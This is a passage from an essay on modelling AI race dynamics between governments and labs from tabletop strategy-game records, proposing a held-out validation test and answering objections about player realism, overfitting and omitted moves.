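The table can also help in choosing combinations of policies. A research programme that makes careful work quicker fails only where governments fear each other. If an agreement to respect the loser's autonomy reduced R from 100 to 30, and both governments believed it, the programme would lead them to choose Safe. Combining the two research programmes is a worse idea, because in the baseline race Fast would again be the better choice and the chance of disaster would be 12.5% instead of zero.

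### A held-out test

A modeller who has read every game record will tend to build a model that fits those records. To find out whether the model covers anything else, the modeller can build it from some games and test it on the rest. Nobody appears to have done this with an AI strategy game. It could go as follows:

1. Split the records by game, so that no game contributes passages to both halves.
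2. Build the codebook and the revised model from the first half only.
3. Write down which kinds of moves the model should be able to represent.
4. Have coders who did not build the model go through the other half and decide, for each move, whether some action or combination of actions represents it.
5. Repeat the last step with the original baseline race, and compare the two scores.

Epstein's study followed a similar rule, since Epstein wrote down the predictions before seeing any results and then scored each one.

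What the test measures depends on which games the modeller holds out. A random split tests whether the model covers more games of the same kind. Building the model from the games that Avin and Fox ran alone and testing it on Gruetzemacher's would also test whether it depends on the facilitators' habits. In 2023, the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into AI regulation, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the games that used it from their study. If records of those games exist, the modeller could use them to test whether a model built from the old rules can represent play under new ones.

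Passing the test is modest evidence. Even if the model can represent every move in 13 held-out games, up to 21% of games could still contain a move it can't represent. A model can also pass by using overly broad actions. For example, a single action called "harm a rival" would represent cyberattacks, blockades, poaching and hostile lobbying. The coders should therefore apply the check from the second section and count a move as represented only if the model's version keeps everything that affected later play.

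The model should also predict decisions in held-out games better than a simple rule does. Suppose those games contain 40 decisions about whether to keep a treaty, and players kept it in 30. A rule that always predicts compliance is right 75% of the time, so a model of defection has to do better than that to justify its extra terms. Decisions that always went the same way can't provide this test. No team in the 43 games delayed deployment, so no model could beat a rule that always predicts immediate deployment.

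### Objections

A student who plays the president of China for an afternoon has no real army or party and loses nothing if a decision goes badly. This is a serious objection to using games to measure how often a move happens, but it matters less for deciding which moves are possible. If a student blockades Taiwan and the model has no blockade, the modeller can ask a specialist whether a real government could do the same.

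Some exercises do use people who are close to power. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members in each of three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In two of the four Robot Insurgency groups, current or former senior officials played roles they knew from experience. The third group had no such officials and consisted mostly of junior analysts, yet it also argued about who was behind the attack. This is weak evidence that seniority matters little, because the script invited every group to discuss that question.

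The officials in Robot Insurgency sat on one side with no opponent, while the players who faced opponents in Intelligence Rising were often students or researchers. Officials who played against rivals could be compared with both groups, and any move that only they made would be a good candidate for the model. They would still be exploring a crisis rather than living through one. Rich Girven of RAND describes the goal of its exercises as preparedness, not prediction.

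**A model with enough structure can fit any behaviour.** With R at 0 and H at 100, two governments may both go Safe, and with R at 100 they race. If a modeller sets R to 100 because the players raced, the model doesn't explain the race, since the modeller would have set R to 0 if they had both gone Safe. A modeller can avoid this by setting R from other evidence, such as the players' answers to the gamble before the game begins. The held-out test also helps, as long as the modeller doesn't adjust the numbers after seeing the held-out games. Even with both safeguards, a modeller can try several structures and report only the one that passed. Publishing the failures too would let readers judge how many structures the modeller tried.

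Models are useful because they leave things out. The baseline race has four cells, and a reader can see in a minute why both labs go Fast. Adding poaching, elections and national blocs would make that reason harder to see without changing it, so the four questions should rule out most candidates. Both labs still race when there is a modest amount of poaching, or when a bloc excludes a rival who could win, so a modeller can usually leave out both.

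A reader of a small model can't tell which omissions are harmless. Someone who knew only the baseline race would recommend research that speeds up careful work, and would have no reason to ask whether governments fear each other. The modeller could add a short list of the moves they considered and rejected, with the threshold at which each would start to matter. This would help readers question the omissions without making the model any larger.
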